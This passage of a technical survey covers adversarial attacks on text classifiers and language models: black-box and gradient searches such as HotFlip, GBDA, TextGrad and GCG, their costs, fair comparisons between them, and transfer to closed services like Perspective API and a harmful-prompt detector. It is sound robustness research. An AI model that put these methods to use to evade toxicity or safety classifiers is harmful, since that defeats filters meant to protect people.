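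Testing this model with only the 2018 attack would have given four times the accuracy measured under the 2020 attack. The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better searching, because each attack draws its substitutes from a different source and so has a different perturbation set. The genetic attack's figures also come from only 50 reviews.

All of these attacks need the model's scores. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that needs only the predicted label. The attack replaces words at random, at up to 30% of the positions, until the label changes. It then restores original words one at a time, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original, for as long as the label stays wrong. Finally, a genetic algorithm improves the remaining substitutions.

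### When greedy search comes close to the best

A greedy attack can miss an error that needs two changes at once. Suppose the attack may change two words. Changing either the first or the second word alone raises the wrong label's score by 0.05, but changing both raises it by 0.60. Changing a third word raises it by 0.10 regardless of what else changes. The greedy attack changes the third word first, then one of the others, for a total gain of 0.15.

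Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, worked out conditions that rule this out. For a set of word positions $S$, let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only words in $S$. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard in general. The function is submodular if, whenever $S$ is contained in a larger set $T$ and position $i$ is in neither,

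$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)$$

This means that being allowed to change one more word helps at most as much after other changes as before them. The example above breaks this rule, because the second word adds 0.05 by itself but 0.55 after the first. If the rule holds, adding the best position at each step achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain, by a classical theorem.

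Lei and colleagues proved that the rule holds for two kinds of classifier. The first is a convolutional network, which looks at short windows of words. The windows must not overlap, the final layer's weights must not be negative, and the network must omit the usual last step of turning scores into probabilities. The attacker may use only substitutions that don't lower the output of any filter in the network. The second is a recurrent network whose memory between words is a single number, with positive weights and an activation function that never decreases and flattens out as its input grows. These conditions are very restrictive. They exclude the LSTM that Lei and colleagues attacked in their own experiments, which had 512 hidden units, and BERT, which is neither convolutional nor recurrent.

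Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee that the attack will find an existing error. Suppose the label changes when the wrong label's score passes 0.5, and the score starts at 0.2. If the best set of changes reaches 0.6, the possible gain is 0.4, but the theorem guarantees a gain of only 0.25. The greedy attack could stop at 0.45, and the text would count as robust. The theorem also doesn't cover TextFooler's method of ranking the words only once, by deletion. It assumes a search that compares all the remaining positions again after every change and can revise its earlier substitutes. The case for greedy attacks on modern models therefore rests on experiments.

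### Simple searches do nearly as well

In 2020 Morris and colleagues released TextAttack, a software library that put the main black-box attacks into a common framework, and a companion study compared the attacks' search methods. Berger and colleagues used the library to test whether elaborate searches were worth the extra computation. The simplest competitive alternative goes through the words in random order, tries one random substitute at a time and keeps it if the score improves. It can go through the text several times. The table shows results for a BERT model that classifies film reviews. Under the strict rules, a substitute had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word and be the same part of speech, and a further check compared the whole sentences. The loose rules allowed any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours.

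| Search | Success, strict rules | Queries | Success, loose rules | Queries | Words changed, loose rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random substitutes | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Greedy, comparing all positions | 20.6% | 35 | 100.0% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 19.4% | 2,659 | 99.6% | 2,579 | 10.3% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456 | 100.0% | 4,010 | 10.5% |

Particle swarm is another search that keeps a population of altered texts. Under the strict rules, it used about 70 times as many queries as the greedy search, and its success rate on reviews was only 1.4 percentage points higher. Berger and colleagues found the likely reason by counting the available substitutes. At a similarity of 0.9, the average word in the embedding space has 0.72 neighbours, so the search often has no substitutes to try. They concluded that the rules were too strict and the target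 models too easy to break for these tests to be very informative about search methods.

With so few allowed texts, a good black-box search can come close to checking them all, so it can estimate a model's robust accuracy fairly well. The three more elaborate searches ended up within three percentage points of each other. But a model that passes has been tested against very few rewordings. Under the loose rules, nearly every search succeeded, and careful searches made smaller edits. The random method changed four times as many words as the greedy one, so many of its successes would disappear if the rules limited the number of changes.

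### Black-box attacks since 2024

Much of the later research on these attacks tries to reduce the number of queries. Ranking words by deletion takes one query per word before the attack changes anything, which adds up when the text is long and the model is large. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) describes a method that deletes half the text at a time, continues with whichever half mattered more and repeats until one word is left. On film reviews, finding the first word took an average of 17 queries, compared with 231 for deleting every word in turn. The saving is smaller over a whole attack because the method has to search again for each further word. On Yelp reviews, it used 32% fewer queries and was five percentage points less effective.

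Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, first look for the most important sentence and then for the most important word in it. They tested six models, from a small version of BERT to Meta's Llama 3. On film reviews, the best new method against the small BERT reduced the average number of queries from 425 to 362 and still succeeded 98% of the time. Against Llama 3, the standard ranking needed 430 queries and none of the new methods got below 415.

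Two papers from 2026 keep much of the original approach. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* uses a genetic algorithm with access to only the model's input and output, as Alzantot and colleagues did eight years earlier. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues still rank tokens by deletion but train a network to propose the substitutes. Training rewards changes that lower the target's confidence in the right label and keep the text similar. Against BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the attack reduced accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries per text, excluding the queries used for training. One successful change replaced the full stop after "people" with a "g", which TextFooler's rules would not allow.

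### Why black-box attacks took over

The evidence that black-box attacks became dominant comes mainly from researchers' own descriptions. Belde and colleagues call ranking by deletion one of the most widely used methods for black-box attacks, and Chen and colleagues call black-box attacks on classifiers a popular research area. As early as 2019, Jin and colleagues described the black-box setting as "more common", though they may have meant that most attackers lack access to a model's internals, not that most papers assume this lack of access.

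Technical difficulty is the best-documented cause. Belinkov and Glass state in their 2018 survey that much research had turned to black-box examples because white-box examples were hard to generate for text. Several of the papers give the same reason. Alzantot and colleagues designed their attack "to avoid the limitations of gradient-based attack methods" and described its use on closed models as an added benefit. Li and colleagues began from the difficulty of using gradients on text.

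Some of these statements exaggerated the problem. Alzantot and colleagues wrote that it was impossible to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input words, although Ebrahimi and colleagues had done essentially this with one-hot vectors in *HotFlip* a few months earlier. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that gradients make it trivial to find the important words. They deleted words one by one because they had chosen not to use gradients. The difficulty of using gradients therefore better explains why researchers began looking for alternatives in 2018 than why they kept using them.

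Many researchers also cited closed commercial models as a reason to use black-box attacks. Gao and colleagues pointed to Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity and runs on Google's servers, and argued that black-box attacks were more realistic because outsiders can't inspect such systems. Ghosh and Rusert made the same argument in 2024. But apart from the tests on Google Translate, the experiments described here used models that the researchers had trained or could download. Gao and colleagues computed the gradients of their target models for a comparison. The researchers had the access that a gradient attack needs and chose not to use it, which makes sense for imitating an outside attacker but not for finding a model's worst case.

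An interest in natural language errors motivated some of the early work. Belinkov and Bisk wanted to know how translation systems cope with real typing mistakes, and Jia and Liang wanted to know whether reading systems understood what they read. Belinkov and Glass also note that many black-box examples imitate common human errors. This interest explains the choice of edits more than the choice of search method, since an attack can also use gradients to pick a misspelling, as *HotFlip* did.

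Ready-made tools probably helped to sustain the use of black-box attacks, although this is an inference. TextAttack can't have started the trend, because it appeared after TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Berger and colleagues took their target models, rival attacks and benchmark results from the TextAttack library or its accompanying study. Researchers also reused test procedures from earlier papers. Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 film reviews, Jin and colleagues cited them when they chose 1,000 examples per dataset, Li and colleagues reused those examples, and Belde and colleagues again sampled 1,000. Anyone who follows these conventions can immediately compare their results with published ones, whereas a new gradient-based test would have needed new baselines. None of these researchers gives this ease of comparison as a reason for choosing a black-box attack.

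Black-box attacks may also have become standard because they make it easier to compare models, though the papers don't give this reason. An attack that uses only a model's output scores can run on a convolutional network, BERT or Llama 3 with almost no changes, while a gradient attack has to fit each model's embeddings and vocabulary. Even scores are not always available. Jia and Liang ran their simpler attack on all sixteen models but their stronger one on only four, because some of the other twelve did not provide the probabilities it needed.

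The same attack can be a harder test for some models than for others. On film reviews, Belde and colleagues succeeded about 98% of the time against Llama 3 but only about 70% against DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and the rate for DeBERTa hardly changed with the method of choosing words. DeBERTa may really have fewer errors on those reviews. Alternatively, its scores may have guided the search less well, or it may have happened to handle the dictionary synonyms that every version of the attack used. Testing these explanations would take an attack that searches differently.

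## How gradient attacks on text were built

The first gradient attacks on text copied the image attacks. The gradient gave the direction in which to move a word's embedding, and the attack then had to find a real word to match. Later attacks variously dealt with the number of possible edits, the lack of small steps, the choice of position, and the errors in the first-order estimate.

### From a moved embedding back to a word

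Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Its dictionary had 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. To replace a word, the attack computed the gradient for its embedding and kept only the signs, which show whether each number should go up or down to make the current label less likely. It then chose the dictionary word whose embedding differed from the original word's in the directions that best matched these signs. It repeated this with other words until the label changed.

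Using only the signs discards a lot of information. Suppose embeddings have three numbers, and the slopes of the loss are 5, −5 and 0.1. One word differs from the original by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.2, which matches all three signs. Another differs by +2, −2 and −0.1, which matches two. The attack picks the first word, although the first-order estimate of the increase in loss is about 1 for the first word and about 20 for the second.

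The attack made the network misclassify all 2,000 training reviews by changing an average of 9 words out of 71. The network had learned to classify these reviews perfectly, but its accuracy on new ones was only 78%. The method did not specify which word to change first, and it had no constraints to preserve grammar or meaning. In one example, it changed "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work.

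Other researchers copied the image attack more closely. *TextBugger* (2018) describes a method that moves all the embeddings in a text by one signed gradient step and then replaces each with the nearest word. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticizes this method for treating every word as equally vulnerable and producing incoherent text.

A third approach restricted the directions in which a word's embedding could move. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) introduced the method. According to *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019), it allows only combinations of the directions towards the word's nearest neighbours. To produce an altered text, the attack finds the word whose embedding moved furthest and replaces it with the word that best matches the move. In one review, it changed "this"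 to "that", which flipped the label from negative to positive. The embeddings now moved towards real words, but the gradient still described points between them.

### HotFlip: ranking every edit at once

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly for classifiers that read text one character at a time. It treats each edit as a swap of one character for another, rather than moving embeddings. One forward pass and one backward pass give a first-order estimate of how each possible replacement in the text would change the loss, so the attack can rank them all.

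The attack treats an insertion or deletion as a series of character replacements. Inserting "!" into "past" to make "pas!t" replaces the "t" in fourth position with "!" and fills the empty fifth position with "t". The attack adds up the estimates for the two replacements. An edit near the start of a long word could get a high total just because it shifts many characters, so the attack divides the total for $N$ replacements by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of the vector that represents the edit. In the experiments, about 80% of the edits it chose were simple replacements, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

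One edit is often not enough, so HotFlip combines several with a beam search. A beam search of width 10 keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts. In each round, the attack computes a new gradient for each of them, ranks the possible next edits and keeps the ten best results. The score for a sequence of $r$ edits is the sum of their first-order estimates:

$$S_r = \sum_{t=1}^{r} \nabla_x J(x_{t-1}) \cdot v_t$$

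Here $v_t$ is the vector that represents edit $t$, and $x_{t-1}$ is the text just before that edit.

For a beam of width $b$ and up to $r$ edits, this takes about $b \times r$ forward passes and as many backward passes. A search that measured every edit exactly would have to try each character of an alphabet of size $|V|$ at each of $L$ positions, for every text in the beam and every round. With a beam of 10, five edits, 200 characters and an alphabet of 100, the costs are

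$$\text{HotFlip: } 10 \times 5 = 50 \qquad\qquad \text{exact search: } 10 \times 5 \times 200 \times 100 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured how much beam search helps HotFlip by counting the characters it had to replace before a classifier stopped labelling a comment as toxic. The average was 13.8 when the attack kept one candidate text at a time, 4.6 when it kept five and 4.5 when it kept ten. Nearly all of the improvement came from about 15% of the comments, most of them repeated profanities that needed many edits. For the other 85%, the average was about 2.2 at all three settings. Replacing random characters took an average of 56 edits.

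HotFlip made the search practical, but its score is a sum of estimates, so their errors add up. To correct for this, Gil and colleagues built HotFlip+, which uses the estimates to discard unpromising edits and then runs the model on many of those that remain. HotFlip+ needed an average of 3.2 replacements with a beam of only three, but took nearly three times as long per comment as HotFlip with a beam of ten. HotFlip also cannot check whether an edit preserves meaning. This is a bigger problem for whole-word replacements than for misspellings, which readers can usually understand. The strict rules described earlier for replacing words left HotFlip with few successful attacks.

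### GBDA: optimising a distribution over texts

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, found a way to take small steps again. Their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. For each position in the text, it stores a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the scores form an $n \times V$ table $\Theta$. The attack adjusts these scores until texts drawn from the distribution tend to fool the model.

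The difficulty is that drawing a token is a random, all-or-nothing choice, so the loss has no useful gradient with respect to the scores. GBDA replaces the draw with the Gumbel-softmax approximation. It adds a random number $g_{i,j}$ to each score, taken from a standard bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. Picking the token with the highest total would draw each token with exactly the right probability. GBDA instead gives every token a weight:

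$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

A lower temperature $T$ concentrates the weights on the token with the highest total. If "film", "movie" and "sausage" have totals of 2, 1 and 0, their weights at $T = 1$ are 67%, 24% and 9%. At $T = 0.1$, "film" gets more than 99.99%. The model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, which changes smoothly with the scores.

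The attack looks for the table that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}\big[\ell(e(\tilde{\pi}), y; h)\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}_g(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho_g(x, \tilde{\pi})$$

The first term measures how far the target model $h$ is from making a mistake. Here $e(\tilde{\pi})$ is the sequence of averaged embeddings, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random draws. The loss $\ell$ is the correct label's score minus the highest wrong label's score, plus a margin, and it is zero once a wrong label leads by at least that margin.

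The second term measures how unlikely the text is according to a separate language model $g$, so it penalises clumsy wording. The third term uses BERTScore to penalise changes in meaning. BERTScore pairs each token in the original with the most similar token in the new text, measures similarity in context and gives rare words more weight. The two $\lambda$ values set the weights of the fluency and similarity terms.

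Guo and colleagues start with a score of 12 or 15 for each original token and 0 for all others. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%. They take 100 gradient steps with ten random draws each. The attack then draws up to 100 real texts from the final distribution and stops when one fools the model. Real texts must be tested because the optimisation only tested blends of tokens, and some real texts may fail even when the objective is low.

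A smaller problem arises when the attack's tokens are converted to ordinary text. The attack might produce "jui" followed by "cy", but the model's tokenizer might split "juicy" into "juic" and "y", which is a different input. Guo and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens, and they measured accuracy after tokenizing the text again.

GBDA searches all positions at once and includes fluency and meaning in the same gradient, but it has to store a table of 3 million scores for a text of 100 tokens, even though most successful attacks change only a few tokens. The language model $g$ also has to use the same vocabulary as the target, so Guo and colleagues had to train a new one to attack BERT. They reported that GBDA took 20 seconds per text and described this as on par with BERT-Attack. In *TEXTGRAD*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) measured 11.4 seconds for GBDA and 1.7 for BERT-Attack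 on short film-review sentences.

GBDA can replace tokens but not insert or delete them. A more basic limitation for robustness testing is that it controls meaning through penalties, which a large enough gain elsewhere in the objective can outweigh. In one news story, it changed "accession talks with Turkey" to "accession talks with Barcelona", which is fluent but changes the facts. Because the penalties don't fix a perturbation set in advance, it is unclear exactly which robust accuracy GBDA's results put an upper bound on.

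### TextGrad: choosing positions and tokens together

Hou and colleagues designed TextGrad to be a text counterpart to projected gradient descent, the standard image attack. It starts with a fixed list of candidate substitutes for each position. As in BERT-Attack, a model trained to fill in missing words generates all the candidates in a single pass.

The attack then has two kinds of choices to make. The variable $z_i$ is 1 if the attack changes position $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The variable $u_{ij}$ is 1 if substitute $j$ is the one it would use there. TextGrad lets both take any value between 0 and 1, with two constraints:

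$$\sum_i \tilde{z}_i \le k, \qquad \sum_j \tilde{u}_{ij} = 1$$

The first limits the attack to $k$ changes, and the second makes the weights of the substitutes at each position add up to 1. Each step works as follows:

1. Treat the weights as probabilities and draw 20 real texts from them.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each text, with respect to both kinds of variables, and average the results.
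3. Move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, then project them back to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints.

The projection step needs a list of weights rather than a list of synonyms. Suppose the attack may change one word, and a gradient step leaves three positions with weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Projection subtracts 0.2 from each weight and replaces the negative result with zero. This gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1 and so meet the one-word limit.

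Adjusting positions and substitutes together also handles the earlier "slow film with a fine cast" example, where the best position to change depended on the replacement. As "sluggish" gains weight among the substitutes for "slow", the gradient for changing that position can grow too.

The loss is similar to GBDA's, but its misclassification term drops to zero as soon as the label changes. After that, only the fluency term contributes to the gradient, so further updates improve the wording instead of increasing the model's error.

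Unlike GBDA, TextGrad computes its gradients on real texts. It still uses the gradient at one text to estimate the effect of switching to another, so the first-order error remains, although averaging over 20 texts should make the estimate less erratic. The formula for the altered text also multiplies $u_{ij}$ by $z_i$, so a draw that leaves a position unchanged provides no information about the substitutes there.

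With Hou and colleagues' settings, one attempt takes 20 steps with 20 texts each, or 400 forward and backward passes. The attack could restart up to ten times but averaged fewer than two restarts. It took 3.7 seconds per sentence, about a third of GBDA's time but two to four times as long as TextFooler, BAE or BERT-Attack. With 50 candidates per position, a text of 100 tokens needs only 5,100 adjustable numbers.

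The candidate list and the limit on changes give TextGrad a well-defined perturbation set, but it can't find errors outside that set. Like GBDA, it only replaces tokens, and like BERT-Attack, it needs a dictionary to filter out antonyms.

### GCG: shortlisting with gradients and choosing with the loss

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, returned to single-token swaps. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, is the GCG search from the earlier measurements on Gemma 2. It works with any loss that has a gradient with respect to the input tokens. For a classifier, the loss to minimise could be the right label's score. The attack starts with some initial tokens in the positions it may change and repeats these steps:

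1. Compute the gradient at all of these positions with one forward and one backward pass.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ replacements with the best first-order estimates.
3. Make $B$ copies of the current text. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all $B$ copies and keep the one with the lowest true loss.

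GCG therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist swaps, as HotFlip+ had done in 2019. HotFlip's single ranking can leave out a position if its estimates are too low, but GCG makes a shortlist of the same size for every position. The older AutoPrompt also checks true losses, but it tests swaps at only one position per round. Zou and colleagues found that GCG did much better with the same number of checks. As they define it, GCG keeps the best of the $B$ copies even if it is worse than the current text, so the loss can rise from one round to the next. This may help the search leave a text that no single swap improves.

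GCG's exact checks require a lot of computation. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), which studies how language models respond to nonsensical prompts, runs the attack on 20 tokens for 1,000 rounds, with a shortlist of 256 replacements for each token and 256 altered copies per round. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million possible swaps in each round. The shortlists contain 5,120 of them, and the attack checks at most 256. A full run takes 1,000 backward passes and more than 256,000 forward passes.

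Zou and colleagues state that these forward passes account for most of the computation, but their share depends on the settings. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces GCG's backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state. The change made the attack 1.5 to 3 times as fast, so the exact gradient must have taken at least a third of the time in those experiments. The formula needs retraining for each new model or objective.

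GCG succeeded about as often with the predicted gradient as with the exact one, which suggests that a rough gradient is good enough for choosing a shortlist. The experiment doesn't show how much better a rough gradient is than none, because it included a comparison with completely random tokens but not with a version of GCG that fills its shortlists at random and still checks the true losses. Chan and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 lacked the same control.

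GCG is still in use. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) calls it a common way to generate adversarial prompts, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the same loop. But the basic method does not keep the text readable or preserve its meaning. Zou and colleagues avoid part of this problem by leaving the original text unchanged and adding tokens after it. To reword a film review, a tester would have to limit the shortlists to permitted synonyms, which may leave so few swaps that the gradient is unnecessary.

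### Carrying an attack to a closed model

All of these attacks need gradients, but the gradients can come from a model other than the target. Gil and colleagues used distillation, which means training one system to imitate another. They trained their own toxicity classifier on public comments and ran HotFlip against it. For each edit HotFlip made, they created a training example with the text, the position of the edit and the new character. They then trained a second network, DistFlip, to predict the position and the character from the text alone.

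DistFlip needs no gradients and makes each edit in 12 milliseconds. Its best version took an average of 5.1 edits to change the classifier's label, compared with 3.2 for HotFlip+, the attack it learned from. Per comment, DistFlip was 19 to 39 times as fast as ordinary HotFlip with beams of five and ten.

Gil and colleagues then tried DistFlip on Perspective API, Google's closed service for scoring toxicity. They edited 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer labeled them toxic, then submitted the results to Perspective. The average toxicity score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost the "toxic" label. That figure includes comments that moved only to "uncertain", the range between 0.3 and 0.7. They did not submit HotFlip's edits, so it is unclear whether DistFlip was more or less effective than HotFlip against Perspective.

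A transfer attack can also use feedback from the target. In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker trains a local BERT model and moves its embeddings in small steps that add up. The attack turns the altered internal state back into text with BERT's word-prediction layer, which takes context into account, rather than by looking up the nearest word. It sends promising texts to the target and receives only a label.

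On film-review sentences, this attack succeeded 94% to 97% of the time against four targets. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradients with random noise of similar size, success fell to between 47% and 57%, so the local model's gradients helped against the other models too. Training the local model on Amazon reviews instead of the target's own dataset lowered success against BERT only from 97% to 96%.

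### How unreliable transfer is

Those high success rates depend on repeated attempts against the target model. Yuan and colleagues also ran their attack against BERT and tested the resulting texts unchanged on RoBERTa, a closely related model. The success rate was 45%, compared with 95% when RoBERTa's own labels guided the search. Texts from black-box attacks transferred no better, with success rates of 45% for particle swarm, 28% for PWWS, 18% for TextFooler and 11% for BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack had been the strongest of these four against BERT, so an attack's strength on one model is a poor guide to how well its texts transfer.

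Hou and colleagues likewise found that attack success dropped sharply when they moved texts among BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, although TextGrad's texts transferred better than most.

If one text fails to fool the target, GBDA can easily draw another from the same distribution. Guo and colleagues optimised distributions on GPT-2 and drew up to 1,000 texts per input to test on BERT. BERT's accuracy on news stories fell from 95.1% to 8.8%, a success rate of about 91%. Yuan and colleagues ran GBDA as a label-only attack on a BERT news classifier, and it succeeded 78% of the time. Across their other targets and datasets, the rate ranged from 54% to 71%. Guo and colleagues also found that GBDA transferred better when they reduced the penalty for changing the meaning, so a high transfer rate may partly reflect texts that are less faithful to the original.

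Transfer remains a research problem in 2026. *SEP-Attack* (2026) presents a new method for it and stresses that the models used to build an attack should be diverse. *DecisionRobust* (2026) takes 10,093 altered inputs built on a model called Jev and tests them unchanged on five other models. The table shows the share of original inputs for which at least one altered version succeeded, counting only versions that passed a review of their meaning.

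| Task | Success on Jev | Lowest of the other five | Highest of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 73.5% | 16.7% | 38.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 64.1% | 23.5% | 62.5% |
| Harmful-prompt detection (PromptShield) | 77.3% | 13.8% | 28.0% |
| Spam text messages | 64.6% | 10.2% | 43.9% |

These figures apply to finished texts, however an attacker finds them. On exam questions, one model was almost as vulnerable as Jev and another was less than half as vulnerable. To a tester who has only transferred texts, the second model's low rate could mean either that it is much more robust or that it fails on different texts from Jev. Accuracy on transferred texts is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but robust accuracy may be much lower.

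The review of meaning also matters more after transfer. Without it, success on the film-review sentences would have been 93.9% on Jev and between 64.6% and 77.6% on the other models. The review removed about a fifth of the successes on Jev and at least half of those on every other model. One likely reason is that some edits changed the right answer. A model that classifies such a text correctly will change its label, which would count as a successful transfer without the review.

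## Experiments that compare the two kinds of attack

An attack that uses gradients has more information than one that only checks the model's scores, but it may still find fewer errors. Several studies have run both kinds of attack and reported which did better. Most of them changed several things at once, so gradients may have little to do with the result.

### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose a gradient-based attack succeeds on 90% of inputs and a black-box attack on 70%. The difference shows the value of gradients only if the two attacks were otherwise alike.

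Experiments that compare white-box and black-box attacks need to use the same perturbation set for both. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, point out that researchers who proposed a new search method often changed the allowed edits as well. An attack that chooses from 50 substitutes per word may beat one that chooses from ten, even if its search method is worse.

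They also need equal compute. A black-box query takes one forward pass through the model, while a gradient takes a forward and a backward pass. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. For a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $L$ tokens, they use the standard approximations

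$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2NL, \qquad C_{\text{backward}} \approx 4NL$$

By this measure, 400 gradients take as much computation as 1,200 queries. Counting only queries leaves out the backward passes, and measuring time in seconds makes the result depend on the hardware and software.

Tuning is harder to equalise. Attacks have settings such as step size and number of restarts, and some black-box attacks are trained models. Chen and colleagues found that their trained attacker consistently reduced the accuracy of generative models further than an untrained version did. If researchers tune their own attack to each dataset but run the others at default settings, the results partly reflect the difference in tuning.

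Finally, the altered texts should be of equal quality. An attack has more ways to succeed if it is allowed to produce clumsy sentences or change the right answer. Limiting the number of changed words doesn't ensure equal quality, because even a single replacement can be a bad synonym.

A tester who only wants the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy can ignore most of these conditions. They only need to run several valid attacks within one perturbation set and combine the results. Fairness matters when the tester wants to know why one attack did better than another, or whether a gradient-based attack would lower a robust accuracy figure obtained with a black-box attack.

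### Early comparisons on small networks

The 2018 comparisons used recurrent and convolutional networks that are very small by current standards, and their black-box and gradient-based attacks were both simple. They still show how much the result of a comparison can depend on which rival attack is chosen.

In one of the more controlled experiments, by Gao and colleagues, the black-box attack reduced accuracy more than the white-box attack. They made the same character edits in every condition, up to a total of 30, and varied only how the attack chose the words or characters to edit. Across eight datasets, the gradient ranking reduced an LSTM's accuracy by an average of about 21% of its original value, while the best black-box ranking reduced it by 68%. (The paper prints 16% for the gradient, but one entry in that average doesn't match the accuracy listed beside it.) On a convolutional network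 that read characters, the figures were 22% and 49%. For that network, the gradient ranking did better than every black-box ranking on only one dataset, a collection of spam emails.

Gao and colleagues concluded that the gradient was not a good measure of a word's importance. Their experiment supports this only for the size of the gradient, which was all the gradient attack used to rank words. Misspelling a word turned it into the "unknown" token, so a first-order estimate of the effect would have multiplied the gradient by the jump from the word's embedding to the unknown token's embedding. The gradient's size alone ignores the length and direction of that jump. One of the black-box rankings made this same replacement and measured the result.

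In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi and colleagues found the opposite, but they used a much weaker black-box attack that tried random character changes. Their gradient attack, which could change up to 10% of the characters in a news story, made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. The black-box attack was clearly less successful.

They also trained classifiers on examples from each kind of attack, then ran HotFlip against all of them.

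| Training | Error on unaltered stories | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With changes chosen by gradient | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training with random changes gave almost no protection against the gradient attack. But the third classifier had trained on examples from HotFlip, and the table doesn't show how the three compare under a different attack.

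The word-level version of HotFlip does not settle the matter either. Strict rules limited it to finding errors on 41 reviews, or 2%. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not run a black-box attack under the same rules, so it is unclear whether a better search would have found more errors or there were few to find.

*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018), a second study from the same group, tested both kinds of training against both kinds of attack. It used models that translate French, German and Czech into English. Each attack edited every word once, by replacing, inserting or deleting a character or by swapping two neighbouring ones. The mix of edits followed that of real spelling mistakes. The black-box attack picked each edit at random, while the white-box attack used gradients to pick it. The table gives BLEU scores for French;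 higher scores mean better translations.

| Training | Unaltered text | Random edits | Edits chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.5 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| With random edits | 34.5 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| With edits chosen by gradient | 37.2 | 32.7 | 31.9 |

A tester who used only random edits would have judged the last two models equally robust, but the gradient attack shows that one translates far worse than the other on edits of the same kind and number. The German and Czech models followed the same pattern.

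The choice of attack mattered much less on the ordinary model, where editing every word ruined the translations with either attack. When Ebrahimi and colleagues tested each type of edit separately, the random attack did more damage than the gradient attack in two of the twelve comparisons, both involving swaps. The gap between the attacks was largest for character replacements, where the attack can choose any letter of the alphabet. Deletions and swaps offer only a choice of position, so a random choice is more likely to be good.

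The gradient helped more when the attack had a specific aim, such as removing one word from the French translation. In these cases, the gradient attack changed an average of 1.9 characters when it succeeded, compared with 7.7 for the random attack, and used about a quarter as many queries. The two attacks took about as long as each other because the gradient attack also had to run backward passes and sort the estimates.

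In both of these studies, the black-box attack did not use the model's scores. Gao and colleagues had already shown that a black-box attack is far more effective when it uses scores to choose words than when it chooses them at random. The HotFlip and translation results therefore show that a directed search finds errors that random edits miss, but not that the search needs gradients.

*TextBugger* describes a white-box and a black-box version of the same attack. The white-box version ranks words by gradient, and the black-box version ranks them by the effect of deleting each one. Both then try five kinds of change to a word, including misspelling it and replacing it with a similar word, and keep the change that most lowers the correct label's score. The white-box version succeeded on 80% to 95% of texts and the black-box version on 58% to 100%. These ranges are not comparable because the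 white-box tests used three models that the researchers had trained, while the black-box tests mainly used commercial services such as Amazon's and Google's.

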